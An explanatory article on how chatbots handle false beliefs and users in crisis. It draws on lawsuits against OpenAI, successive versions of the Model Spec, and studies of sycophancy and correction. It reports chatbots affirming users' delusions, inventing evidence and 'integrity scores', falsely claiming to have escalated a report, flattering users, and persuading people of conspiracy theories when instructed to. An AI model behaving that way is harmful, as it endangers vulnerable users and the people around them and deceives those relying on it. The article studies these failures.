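# False Premises, Users in Crisis and Self-Harm Guardrails in Chatbots

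## What must a chatbot decide when a user is in crisis or believes something false?

ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, and Claude, made by Anthropic, are general-purpose chatbots, programs that use a large language model to reply to nearly anything a person types. People ask them for help with homework, code and recipes, and also write to them when they are in despair or believe something false. Neither company markets its chatbot as a health product, yet NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports a survey in which three in ten adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health.

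Developers therefore write behaviour specifications, which describe how their models should act (OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec). A guardrail is any measure against harmful replies, whether trained into the model or run outside it. Lawsuits have challenged both. The estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that OpenAI told ChatGPT not to challenge false premises, and the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT's safeguards failed over months of conversation.

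Saying that a chatbot "decides" is shorthand. The model produces text, and people at the company have settled beforehand, in general terms, what sort of text it should be. Each conversation still leaves open whether the user's belief is false, what kind of false belief it is, and how close the user is to harm. Judging the belief doesn't settle the risk of harm, or the reverse, because many people in crisis believe nothing false and most people with a false belief are not in crisis.

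### Four kinds of false premise

A false premise is something untrue that a user's message states or assumes. This definition covers both a wrong date and a delusion during a psychotic episode, so it needs subcategories.

The mildest kind of false premise is a factual error. For example, a user might ask why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, when he won it chiefly for explaining the photoelectric effect. A chatbot can mention this without harming anyone. A contested opinion is harder to classify because people disagree about whether it is false. If a user wants help with an essay and assumes that rent control always backfires, many economists would agree with that premise and many tenants' groups would not, so correcting it means taking a side.

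"Everyone would be better off without me" is phrased as a fact but expresses a hopeless belief about oneself. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) explain in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* that psychologists call this belief perceived burdensomeness, and that one influential theory of suicide includes it as a contributor to the wish to die. They surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had gone to an AI system for emotional support. Most were already in clinical care. Their most common reason for turning to a chatbot was that they did not want to burden other people. This is much milder than thinking others would be better off without you, and the survey doesn't show that one leads to the other. Still, the overlap is a problem for anyone designing replies, because advice to call a friend asks the person to do what they believe would burden others.

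In ordinary psychiatric usage, a delusion is a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not change, and chatbots can help to build one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, read more than a million words of one man's ChatGPT transcripts for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). For nearly a month, the replies encouraged the man, Allan Brooks, to think that the world's fate was in his hands and that signals from his future self were evidence he could not die. Brooks eventually stopped believing this, so a strict clinician might not call it a delusion, but much of the false premise had come from the chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, also found replies that endorsed elaborate stories of persecution and grandiose spiritual identities, sometimes with the single word "CONFIRMED". Some users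 had gone on to act on such beliefs.

These kinds overlap. "My colleagues are plotting against me" may be an accurate report of office politics or an early sign of psychosis, and a chatbot can't tell which from the sentence alone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges more generally that a model has only the current interaction to go on and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent.

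### How close to harm

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) adopts a definition of a mental health crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope. People in crisis often have suicidal thoughts, but a manic episode or a terrifying delusion can be a crisis without them. Some people also injure themselves with no wish to die, which is why companies usually write "suicide and self-harm".

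Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or the intent to act. In passive ideation, a person wishes to be dead, or not to wake up, without thinking of doing anything to bring it about. A plan means that the person has thought about how or when, and intent means that the person expects to go through with it. Someone can have a plan for years without intending to use it, and someone else can have intent with hardly any plan. Imminent danger is a judgement that serious injury is likely to happen very soon, though how soon is disputed.

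Anthropic says its procedures for handling safety concerns reported by users or outsiders assess two of these dimensions, the "specificity and imminency" of suicide risk. Those procedures allow time to think, while a chatbot replies within seconds.

Reviewing earlier tests, Varadarajan and colleagues note that models answered suicide-related questions appropriately when the risk was very high or very low, but diverged from expert judgement in between. Someone who mentions in passing that they would not mind failing to wake up tomorrow falls in that middle range. A crisis script may strike that person as an overreaction, while a casual answer may miss the only hint they give. In the researchers' own survey, respondents with more severe conditions were less keen for a chatbot to escalate to crisis help, even though they are the users a company would most want to refer to a human.

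### How many users

The most commonly quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which gives shares of weekly users and of messages. The last column below applies those shares to 900 million weekly users, the count NPR used when it repeated the suicide figure in August 2026.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week, at 900 million |
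|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. The user share in the suicide row includes only people whose conversations contain *explicit* indicators of planning or intent, so it leaves out those who voice only passive ideation. The message share is broader and includes implicit signs of ideation. The number of people who tell ChatGPT in some form that they would rather be dead is presumably larger than 1.35 million a week, but OpenAI has not said by how much.

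Rare events are also hard to count accurately, a problem OpenAI compares to screening for an uncommon disease. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the disease, and a test catches every case but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000. The test will flag about ten healthy people for each sick one. Small changes in what the company counts as a case can therefore change its estimate a lot, and OpenAI warned that its numbers might change materially. The same arithmetic applies to any guardrail that has to identify the few users in danger among the many who are not.

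Sharma and colleagues published more recent numbers for Claude, but they counted conversations, whereas OpenAI counted users. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe "reality distortion potential", meaning the exchange could lead someone to false beliefs about the world, whether or not it did. In a separate set of chats that users had submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases of this and related problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, though the mix of people sending feedback may have changed.

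### What a reply can do

A chatbot can agree with a false premise, correct it, or explore it by asking about the belief without saying whether it is true. It can refuse a request or redirect the user to human help, such as a crisis line, an emergency service, a clinician or a trusted person. Some products can also end the chat or alert somebody.

A single reply can correct, redirect and explore. OpenAI published a model answer to a terrified user who writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The answer acknowledges the fear, then flatly denies that any aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It can rule this out without knowing what the user saw in the sky, which it leaves open. It then offers a short calming exercise and suggests talking to a professional, a friend or the American crisis line 988. It ends by asking which part feels most frightening.

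Agreement is the most criticized reply because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answer less accurate or harms the user's interests. Agreeing with a mistake about Einstein leads to a bad essay, but agreeing with a user who says "everyone would be better off without me" could contribute to their death.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to decline the unsafe part of a request and answer the rest with care where it safely can. Unsafe requests are hard to recognize because an ordinary question can mean something quite different when it follows signs of distress. Refusals are uncommon in practice. Anthropic found that Claude resisted what the user asked for in under 10% of coaching and counselling chats, typically for safety reasons.

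A chatbot can easily refer a user to a crisis line, but this may achieve little, because giving someone a phone number does not by itself connect them to a trained person. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, died by suicide in February 2025 after months of confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. NPR reports that ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to her, but it is unclear whether she ever made contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person with intent to die needs a connection to a human trained in assessing suicide risk.

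Ending the chat is rarer. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end "abusive" or "harmful" conversations (Parisi, 2025, *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude's Well-Being*). The feature came out of the company's work on the possible welfare of its models, and Anthropic called it an extreme measure.

Alerting another person is the strongest step, and it depends on systems outside the model. OpenAI notifies parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when it detects possible self-harm, and it has announced a trusted-contact feature that lets adults name someone to receive a similar notice. How well the parental alerts work is disputed. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the non-profit Common Sense Media, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating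 on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, and no alert came. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to switch on after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have been over before the feature was active. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, includes both that reply and the testers' response that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only those with weeks of such conversations set off a notification. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a parent who links accounts on the evening of a crisis may have no working alert that night.

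A chatbot can also claim to have alerted someone when it hasn't. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened to him, ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation inside OpenAI for review. Adler counts this among the chatbot's false promises.

### How a written rule reaches the model

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text, and then tune it. In a common method described by Sharma and colleagues, people judge the model's replies, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training. Developers now also use the behaviour specification to generate training examples for tuning.

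A specification is too general to settle how a chatbot should reply to a manic user, so OpenAI also writes more detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing ideal and undesired behaviour in sensitive conversations. More than 170 clinicians helped with the October 2025 update, some writing ideal replies and others rating the model's. Their ratings agreed 71 to 77% of the time, so the experts disagreed about what the model should learn on roughly a quarter of judgements.

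OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which a user can. Prohibitions on contributing to direct physical harm are hard rules, while truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction is supposed to override. A user who asks for a reply from a different factual standpoint may get one, but the model should not adopt that standpoint merely because the user seems to want it.

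Other guardrails operate outside the trained model. Anthropic adds a "system prompt", a set of standing instructions, to the start of every conversation on its Claude.ai site. It also runs a classifier, a separate, smaller model that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk. When the classifier detects them, a banner appears with helplines for the user's country, and this can happen regardless of what Claude has written. A specification for the model therefore describes only part of what a user will see.

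OpenAI says the Model Spec describes target behaviour, usually up to three months ahead of how its models currently behave, and is "not a claim" that they already behave that way. According to its post, models can fall short because training lags behind a new rule or teaches something that conflicts with it, because no training covers every situation, and because a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers elsewhere.

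A chatbot can fall far short of its developer's longstanding goals. In October 2025, OpenAI said one such goal was for its models not to affirm ungrounded beliefs linked to distress. On OpenAI's own test of more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations, the version of GPT-5 released that August met the desired standard 27% of the time, and the updated version met it 92% of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail them, so neither rate applies to average chats.

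Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the conversations most likely to distort their beliefs, values or actions, so a company that trains on approval will partly reward behaviour its specification forbids. People can also overrule the specification. In early 2025 OpenAI tested a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH, according to New York Times reporting in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company had recently listed sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid, and the team in charge of the chatbot's tone warned that HH was too eager to validate its users. HH did well on the performance metrics, and OpenAI released it.

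## Was ChatGPT told not to challenge false premises?

OpenAI released HH despite having a written rule against sycophancy. In two lawsuits, the plaintiffs blame the written rules themselves. They allege that OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's instructions around the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, and that the rewrite left the chatbot agreeing with people who had lost touch with reality. They have worded this allegation in two ways, and OpenAI's published texts support one far better than the other.

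### The Adams and Doe complaints

Suzanne Adams, who was 83, lived in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. On 3 August 2025 he killed her and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft and others that December. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a June 2026 order on coordinating the California cases, lists the suit.

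According to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025), the bank alleges that months of ChatGPT replies confirmed Soelberg's belief that he was under constant surveillance. The replies allegedly treated receipts and shipping delays as things to decode, listed more than ten attempts on his life, and described his mother's printer as a surveillance device that she knew about. The bank relies on conversations Soelberg posted on social media. Jay Edelson, one of its lawyers, expects the chat logs to show the same pattern in detail.

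The bank's complaint words the allegation in two ways. It alleges that OpenAI "loosened critical safety guardrails, instructing ChatGPT not to challenge false premises", according to a passage quoted by Fortune (2025). It also alleges, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that OpenAI changed the programming "to stop requiring it to reject users' false premises". Under the second wording, ChatGPT could still reject false premises but no longer had to.

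The first passage is also imprecise about dates. In it, the bank says the GPT-4o redesign included an instruction to stay engaged even in the face of "imminent real-world harm". That phrase comes from the Model Spec of February 2025, published nine months after GPT-4o launched, in which OpenAI told the model to try to prevent such harm.

Edelson PC's complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in April 2026, concerns Doe's former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. GPT-4o allegedly called his work a "remarkable breakthrough", told him that powerful forces were watching him, and interpreted helicopters near his home as evidence of this surveillance. When Doe urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

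He also had ChatGPT assess her. It allegedly produced dozens of reports styled as clinical documents, one of which gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. He sent reports like these to her family, friends and colleagues. In August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it classified under "Mass Casualty Weapons", rejected his appeal the same day, and restored his access with an apology the next day. Doe reported him to the company in November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and, she says, never contacted her again. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

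Doe has no direct access to his chat logs. Her lawyers reconstructed the conversations from the reports he circulated, his emails and the changes she saw in him. One of those emails doesn't fit their argument well. He wrote that ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken", but that it recognized his findings after "thousands of hours of consistent, reproducible input". His condition makes him an unreliable witness to his own conversations, and the early disagreement may have come from an older model. But if GPT-4o did dispute his beliefs at first and accept them later, something that weakens with use would explain the change better than a standing instruction never to challenge him.

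Doe's lawyers allege that guidelines dated July 2022 required ChatGPT to reject false premises, and that OpenAI had removed this requirement by the time it deployed GPT-4o. They do not allege that OpenAI told ChatGPT not to challenge false premises. Edelson's firm acts in both cases, so the second complaint is hardly independent confirmation of the first. It may state the same idea more carefully.

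### A ban and a missing requirement

Suppose a user writes that the helicopter over his house is following him. If OpenAI had banned challenging false premises, the people who rate replies during training would mark down a reply that gently doubted this, and the model would learn to stop doubting. If OpenAI had only dropped a requirement to challenge them, raters would judge the same reply by their other instructions, such as a general demand for accuracy.

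Users tend to like agreement, as the thumbs-up data from Claude in the previous section suggests, so a company that trains on their approval needs something to counteract that preference. Deleting a rule that did so might therefore do as much damage as banning challenges to false premises. This is the best argument for treating the deletion as serious, even if nobody at OpenAI ever wrote "do not challenge".

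A plaintiff could prove a ban with a single document that contains it. Proving a deletion takes two documents that served the same purpose, with the rule in the earlier one and nothing equivalent in the later one. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI could have kept the earlier rule, which would show that a safer design was available and that the company already knew how to build it.

The word "told" also needs care, because accounts differ on how directly the guidelines control ChatGPT. In a publicity summary of their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Adam Raine's parents describe the guidelines as supplying the motivations behind "every action ChatGPT takes". OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes a much weaker influence, in which the guidelines reach the model only through the human ratings used in tuning, a process the company compared to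 training a dog. On that account, deleting a line from the guidelines would change what some reviewers rewarded from then on, but it would not remove a behaviour the model had already learned. Keeping the line would not have guaranteed the behaviour either.

### What the 2022 guidelines were for

OpenAI released the earlier document, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, in February 2023 in response to conservative commentators who were accusing ChatGPT of liberal bias. It is a short extract from the instructions OpenAI gave its reviewers. Fortune (2023) reported that the guidelines dated from July 2022 and that OpenAI had updated them that December, shortly after ChatGPT's launch.

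Under one part of the guidelines, ChatGPT had to refuse outright any request for "inappropriate content", a category that included hate, harassment, the glorification of violence and incitement to self-harm. Another part covered "culture war" topics, and The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduced its lists of dos and don'ts. According to these lists, ChatGPT should offer to describe several viewpoints on a controversial question and write an argument for using more fossil fuels if a user wants one. It should not side with a political party or judge one group as good or bad.

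Doe's lawyers, Edelson PC, quote the refusal rule but only paraphrase the false-premise rule. They say the guidelines "directed the system to reject false premises presented by the user" to stop harmful exchanges and push back when a user presented something false as true. There is little reason to doubt that some such rule existed, because OpenAI wrote the document and anyone can check it. The purpose the lawyers give is more doubtful, because OpenAI described the extract as the portion of its guidelines on political and controversial topics. In that context, a rule about false premises would mainly help with loaded questions, such as one asking why a politician did something the politician never did.

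The rule, read literally, would also apply to a man who thinks his printer is spying on him. But training a model to handle that case is harder than seeing that the rule covers it. A reviewer who had learned from the guidelines to correct a loaded question about an election would not have learned from that how to recognize or answer someone with paranoia. So the deletion, if it happened, removed a general habit of correction that might have helped. The complaint comes close to calling the rule a safeguard for people with delusions, which goes beyond what is known about why OpenAI wrote it.

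### "Don't try to change anyone's mind"

The later document is the first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), published on 8 May, five days before GPT-4o came out. In it, "the assistant" means the model in its role as a conversation partner. Doe's lawyers are right that no sentence in it tells the assistant to reject false premises, but no sentence forbids the assistant from challenging them either.

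The nearest thing to a ban is a section headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind", a heading that on its own sounds much like what the bank alleges. OpenAI wrote that the assistant should "aim to inform, not influence", and should make users feel heard and their opinions respected. But a few lines later it added that when this aim clashes with factual accuracy, "the model should still present the facts", while acknowledging that users can ultimately believe whatever they want. OpenAI called these "extreme cases", which suggests that its writers were thinking of opinions and expected the clash to be rare. But with a user who has a delusion, it arises in practically every message.

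OpenAI illustrated the section with a user who says the Earth is flat. In the approved reply, the assistant says that some people believe this but scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere, and offers to talk about it. When the user insists that it is flat and refuses to argue, the approved reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the assistant isn't there to persuade anyone. OpenAI's example of a worse reply keeps disagreeing and cites the overwhelming evidence.

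So the assistant challenges the premise once and then drops it if the user objects. This second step is the plaintiffs' best textual evidence. Dropping the matter is polite with a flat-earther, since more argument would achieve nothing and the belief does little harm. Someone who believes that his mother is poisoning him will also refuse to argue, but letting the matter rest is much riskier, and OpenAI made no exception for such users. A reviewer who followed the flat-earth example could have marked down a response for the persistence that such a user might need, though whether persistence would help him is a separate and harder question.

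Even so, the assistant never agrees in the approved reply that the Earth is flat. It lets the subject drop, which is very different from listing attempts on a man's life. Several other passages in the same document discourage the kind of replies that the bank and Doe describe. OpenAI asked for information that is "clear and evidence-based" and for less attention to opinions without substantial backing. It compared the assistant to a high-integrity employee who suggests a course correction when a request goes astray but respects the manager's final decision. Telling Soelberg that the printer was watching him would be a confident wrong answer, which OpenAI ranked as the worst kind of answer, below giving none.

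A different passage, which isn't about persuasion, is relevant to Doe's case. OpenAI told the assistant never to refuse to transform or analyse material the user had supplied, for example by summarizing or classifying it, as long as it added no significant new information. A man who supplies a one-sided story about a breakup and wants it turned into a report is asking for something close to that. The exception doesn't license the reports Doe received, because integrity scores and talk of "covert psychological abuse" surely count as new information. But it does show how a false premise can get through without any discussion of whether it is true, because the user asks for a document that assumes he is right about his former partner and never asks whether he is.

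### Whether the 2024 text shaped GPT-4o

Doe's lawyers say the May 2024 Spec had replaced the 2022 safeguards by the time GPT-4o was deployed. Near the top of the Spec, OpenAI wrote, "We have not yet used the Model Spec in its current form". It called the text a first draft, intended to guide the researchers and raters who would create training data. GPT-4o launched five days after the Spec was published, which is too little time to train and release a large model, so the launch version cannot have learned from the Spec as published. The Verge reported at the time that the Spec would not immediately affect models already released, such as GPT-4.

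This is only limited help to OpenAI, because the same passage says that parts of the Spec came from documentation the company had already used in training. "Don't try to change anyone's mind" may have been one of those parts, in which case something like it shaped GPT-4o from the start, or it may have been new. Outsiders can't tell, but OpenAI's internal reviewer instructions from 2023 and early 2024 would settle the question if they are disclosed in the lawsuits.

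The same gap weakens the claim of deletion. OpenAI released an extract from its guidelines in 2023 and a draft in 2024 whose list of rules, in its own words, "isn't meant to be exhaustive". If a line is in the extract but not the draft, OpenAI may have dropped it in practice, or may have kept it in a longer document that reviewers went on using. Comparing the two published texts therefore gives reason to suspect a deletion but doesn't prove one. In the autumn of 2025, the company was still warning that the public Spec "may not include every detail".

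The May 2024 draft was also out of date by 2025. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o until it retired the model in February 2026. Soelberg died in August 2025 after several months of conversations, and most of the messages Doe describes are also from 2025. If any published version of the rules bears on what the two men read, it is more likely to be one from that year.

### The rules after February 2025

OpenAI warned in its February 2023 post that too much customization could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs", but the 2024 draft has no rule that mentions sycophancy. The next version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 12 February, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". OpenAI wrote there that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". It may sympathize with a person's reasons for holding a view, but it should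 not change its own stance just to agree.

In the same version, OpenAI dropped the heading about changing minds and grouped its rules on objectivity under "Seek the truth together". The assistant still should not push its own agenda, but OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the update that a good assistant also clarifies assumptions and gives critical feedback where appropriate. This favours challenging users more than the flat-earth example did, which is the opposite of the change the bank alleges. Doe's lawyers say that OpenAI "weakened the rules further" in February 2025, but the changes they list concern self-harm, where the wording changed differently.

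The new rule is easiest to apply when a user asks a question or states an opinion, because then the model has a stance to keep or abandon. When the false premise is part of a task, as with Doe's reports, the model can do the task without taking a stance. The old requirement to reject false premises, at least as Doe's lawyers paraphrase it, would have covered that case more directly.

The 11 April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) kept the rule against sycophancy. Later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which its staff had called HH, and withdrew it within days. The company described the updated model as "overly flattering or agreeable". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' specifications, cites the episode as a case of a model becoming more sycophantic despite its developer's rules. The episode is the clearest evidence available of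 how little the written rules controlled the model's behaviour, since the model broke the rule so plainly that OpenAI had to withdraw it.

Withdrawing one update did not fix the model. In August 2025, the month Adams died, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o "fell short" in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Until then, the Model Spec had no rule specifically about delusions. A rater dealing with a user like Soelberg would have had to infer one from the passages on accuracy, sycophancy and mental health.

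OpenAI filled that gap in the 27 October version of its *Model Spec* (2025). It extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and asked the assistant to acknowledge what the user feels without reinforcing ideas that are inaccurate or could do harm. For a user in this state, this instruction is clearer than anything the 2022 extract is known to have contained, because it gives separate guidance for the feeling and the belief. The update came almost three months after the deaths in Old Greenwich.

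Challenging false premises is still not a hard rule for ChatGPT, because users can explicitly override its default of truthfulness. This is harmless when a novelist asks it to assume that the Earth is flat, but worrying when a user tells it to assume that his family is plotting against him. OpenAI's hard rules against contributing to physical harm might apply to the second request, if the model recognizes the danger.

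### How much of the charge survives

In its public response to the Adams suit, OpenAI neither denied that a rule on false premises had once existed nor explained what became of it. Jason Deutrom, a spokesperson, told Courthouse News that the situation was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that the company would review the filings. He added that OpenAI continued to improve ChatGPT's training to recognize signs of distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support.

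The Model Spec contains no sentence instructing ChatGPT not to challenge false premises. The 2024 draft requires the assistant to present the facts even to someone who doesn't want them. It does discourage pressing the point after the user has objected, and a lawyer could fairly argue that for a person with a delusion this has much the same effect as an instruction not to challenge false premises. That argument depends on the draft's flat-earth example having influenced GPT-4o's training, which remains unproven, and having survived the February 2025 revision, which seems unlikely.

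The claim that OpenAI deleted the rule is better supported. If the paraphrase is accurate, the old rule explicitly required ChatGPT to reject false premises. The published texts replaced this with a softer duty to present the facts, and later with a rule against sycophancy. Only OpenAI's internal documents can show whether its raters ever stopped applying the old rule.

Neither version of the charge accounts for the replies. If the quotations in the two complaints are accurate, GPT-4o not only failed to object to the delusions but also supplied new evidence for them, named enemies, and invented scores. No version of the rules permitted that, including the draft the lawyers quote. A jury could still find the product defective, since a product can be dangerous without any written instruction to make it so. The texts suggest that the main fault lay in what OpenAI's training rewarded and in what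 the company was prepared to release. A smaller fault was that, for more than a year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI's published rules included advice on how to treat a user who thinks the Earth is flat but not one who is delusional.

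## Should a chatbot challenge a false belief, and how?

In OpenAI's flat-earth example from 2024, the assistant states the facts once and drops the subject when the user objects. Under the company's rules since October 2025, the assistant should acknowledge the feelings of users with delusions without reinforcing the belief. Whether either approach is good depends on how contradiction affects people. There is now some decent evidence on this, mostly from people who are not ill.

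### Reasons to hold back

Respect for users' autonomy is an argument against challenging their beliefs, even when the chatbot is right. Adults may believe what they like, and someone who asks for a birthday poem for a Sagittarius hasn't asked for the chatbot's opinion of astrology.

Scale is another concern. ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users all get their replies from models that one company trained, so a slight slant on a disputed question would appear in every conversation about it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that leading models increased people's belief in conspiracy theories when researchers instructed the models to mislead. The researchers warn that a model's provider could mislead the public this way without losing its trust. But people in the experiments who received a correction straight afterwards typically ended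 up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

The model can also be wrong. A chatbot whose training data stops in the spring may tell a user that a summer event never happened. Mistakes about the user's own life are worse, because some people's relatives do spy on them, and others may have often disbelieved them already.

Another risk of challenging a false belief is that a user who feels lectured may switch to a less careful chatbot and lose whatever help the first one was giving. The evidence for this is weak. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that people trusted flattering models more and were more willing to use them again. But their participants were discussing ordinary quarrels, and saying they would return to a flattering model doesn't show that people would leave a chatbot that disagrees with them. The argument also suits companies, which already want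 to keep their users.

### Reasons to speak up

The simplest reason to challenge a false belief is honesty. A chatbot that explains how relativity won Einstein the Nobel Prize misleads the user, even if the user made the mistake first.

Respecting a user's beliefs also does not protect the people those beliefs are about, so autonomy is a poor reason to go along with a belief that endangers someone else. Suzanne Adams took no part in her son's conversations with ChatGPT, and Jane Doe took no part in the conversations that allegedly produced reports on her character.

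Users may also trust a chatbot more than they should. Common Sense Media (2025) warned that teenagers who find a chatbot reliable for homework may trust it just as much on mental health, where it is less reliable. When a person treats the replies as a second opinion, as Doe's former boyfriend allegedly did with his sanity score, a chatbot that merely goes along with a false belief confirms it for them.

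The arguments for challenging a false belief conflict with the arguments for restraint less often than they seem to. Most arguments for challenge object to agreeing with users, while most arguments for restraint object to pressing them, and a reply can avoid both. How much room it has to do so depends on the kind of belief.

### Factual errors

Autonomy barely matters when someone has a date wrong, since they would nearly always rather know and few would end the conversation over the correction. A more relevant objection is that the model itself may be wrong. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) measured this kind of error in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*.

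A false presupposition is something untrue that a question takes for granted. Developers can instruct a model to list what a question presupposes and check each item before it answers. Wang and colleagues tried several similar methods on four sets of questions. The methods that caught more false presuppositions also tended to reject more true ones.

When Google's Gemini 3 Flash was tested on questions about facts from a public database, with web search switched on, its fact-checking step caught 94% of the false presuppositions but also rejected 24% of the true ones. The researchers then read 100 real questions that people had put to chatbots and judged that about 13 contained a false presupposition. If 1,000 questions arrived in that proportion, each with one presupposition, the model would rightly correct about 122 people and wrongly correct about 206.

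On questions about cancer, it did worse and accepted at most a third of the true presuppositions in any set-up. When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% figure, the best policy was to let the model answer without telling it to look for mistakes.

A hundred questions is a small sample, and people who ask about medicine or law may well be wrong more often. The database questions concern fairly obscure facts, so the ratio of 122 to 206 is probably too pessimistic for everyday use. Still, a blanket instruction to reject false premises, like the one allegedly in OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, has a drawback that the plaintiffs' lawyers have no reason to mention.

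Without such an order, models often fail to challenge false claims. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. For the most forceful requests, the failure rate was between 37% and 70%.

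Those figures count a noncommittal reply to a false claim as a failure, so they overstate outright agreement. A language model also wrote most of the requests, and the models tested date from 2025. But the researchers themselves read 240 of the bad replies from two openly available models. In 43% of these, the model had picked out supporting evidence, omitted contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, it had invented evidence, nearly always because the user had demanded an article.

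The form of the request matters even more in *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight models 300 false statements, first alone and then inside a routine task. The task included background, an output format and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the statements when they appeared alone and 10% when they appeared inside a task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 99% and 68%.

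The instruction against comments partly explains these results, and a model that obeys it is at least doing what the user asked. The researchers also tried up to ten versions of the task for each statement. They report how many tries it took to get compliance, which suggests that one success was enough to count. If so, a single request would succeed less often than the figures imply. Even allowing generously for this, the gap is big, and it fits the reports in the Doe case.

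Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the internal workings of Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models. Its internal signals of surprise at the false statement were much the same whether or not it corrected the statement. They conclude that the model detects the error but doesn't act on it. If they are right, teaching models more facts won't help much, and developers would do better to train them to add a short correction while doing the task.

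### Contested opinions and conspiracy theories

The case for restraint is strongest when a user's essay assumes that rent control always backfires. Nobody has shown the user to be wrong, and a chatbot that nudged every such essay in one direction would have real political influence. It can still mention that tenants' groups dispute the premise, which a student might want to know before a teacher raises it, and the user is free to ignore the point.

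Conspiracy theories are more awkward, because the evidence plainly contradicts many of them, yet people hold them as part of their outlook on the world. The best experiments on whether chatbots can correct false beliefs also involve conspiracy theories. In studies published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A GPT-4 model then argued against those reasons over several turns. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that a short conversation could not do this.

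Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested why it worked by removing possible causes one at a time across two experiments with 2,193 American adults. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. In other groups, they roughly halved the length of the replies, instructed the model to inform rather than persuade, or replaced the conversation with one message written for each participant. The effect persisted under all these changes. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or arguments.

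This somewhat weakens the autonomy objection. A chatbot apparently needs only relevant facts to correct someone, and it can be open about what it is doing. The user can check those facts and reject them. OpenAI's old distinction between informing and influencing also looks less sharp, since informing people influenced them.

If one good message produces most of the change in belief, a chatbot in the flat-earth example may also lose little by setting out the evidence once and not persisting. OpenAI's approved reply cited a scientific consensus but gave no evidence, and evidence is roughly what Costello and colleagues found indispensable.

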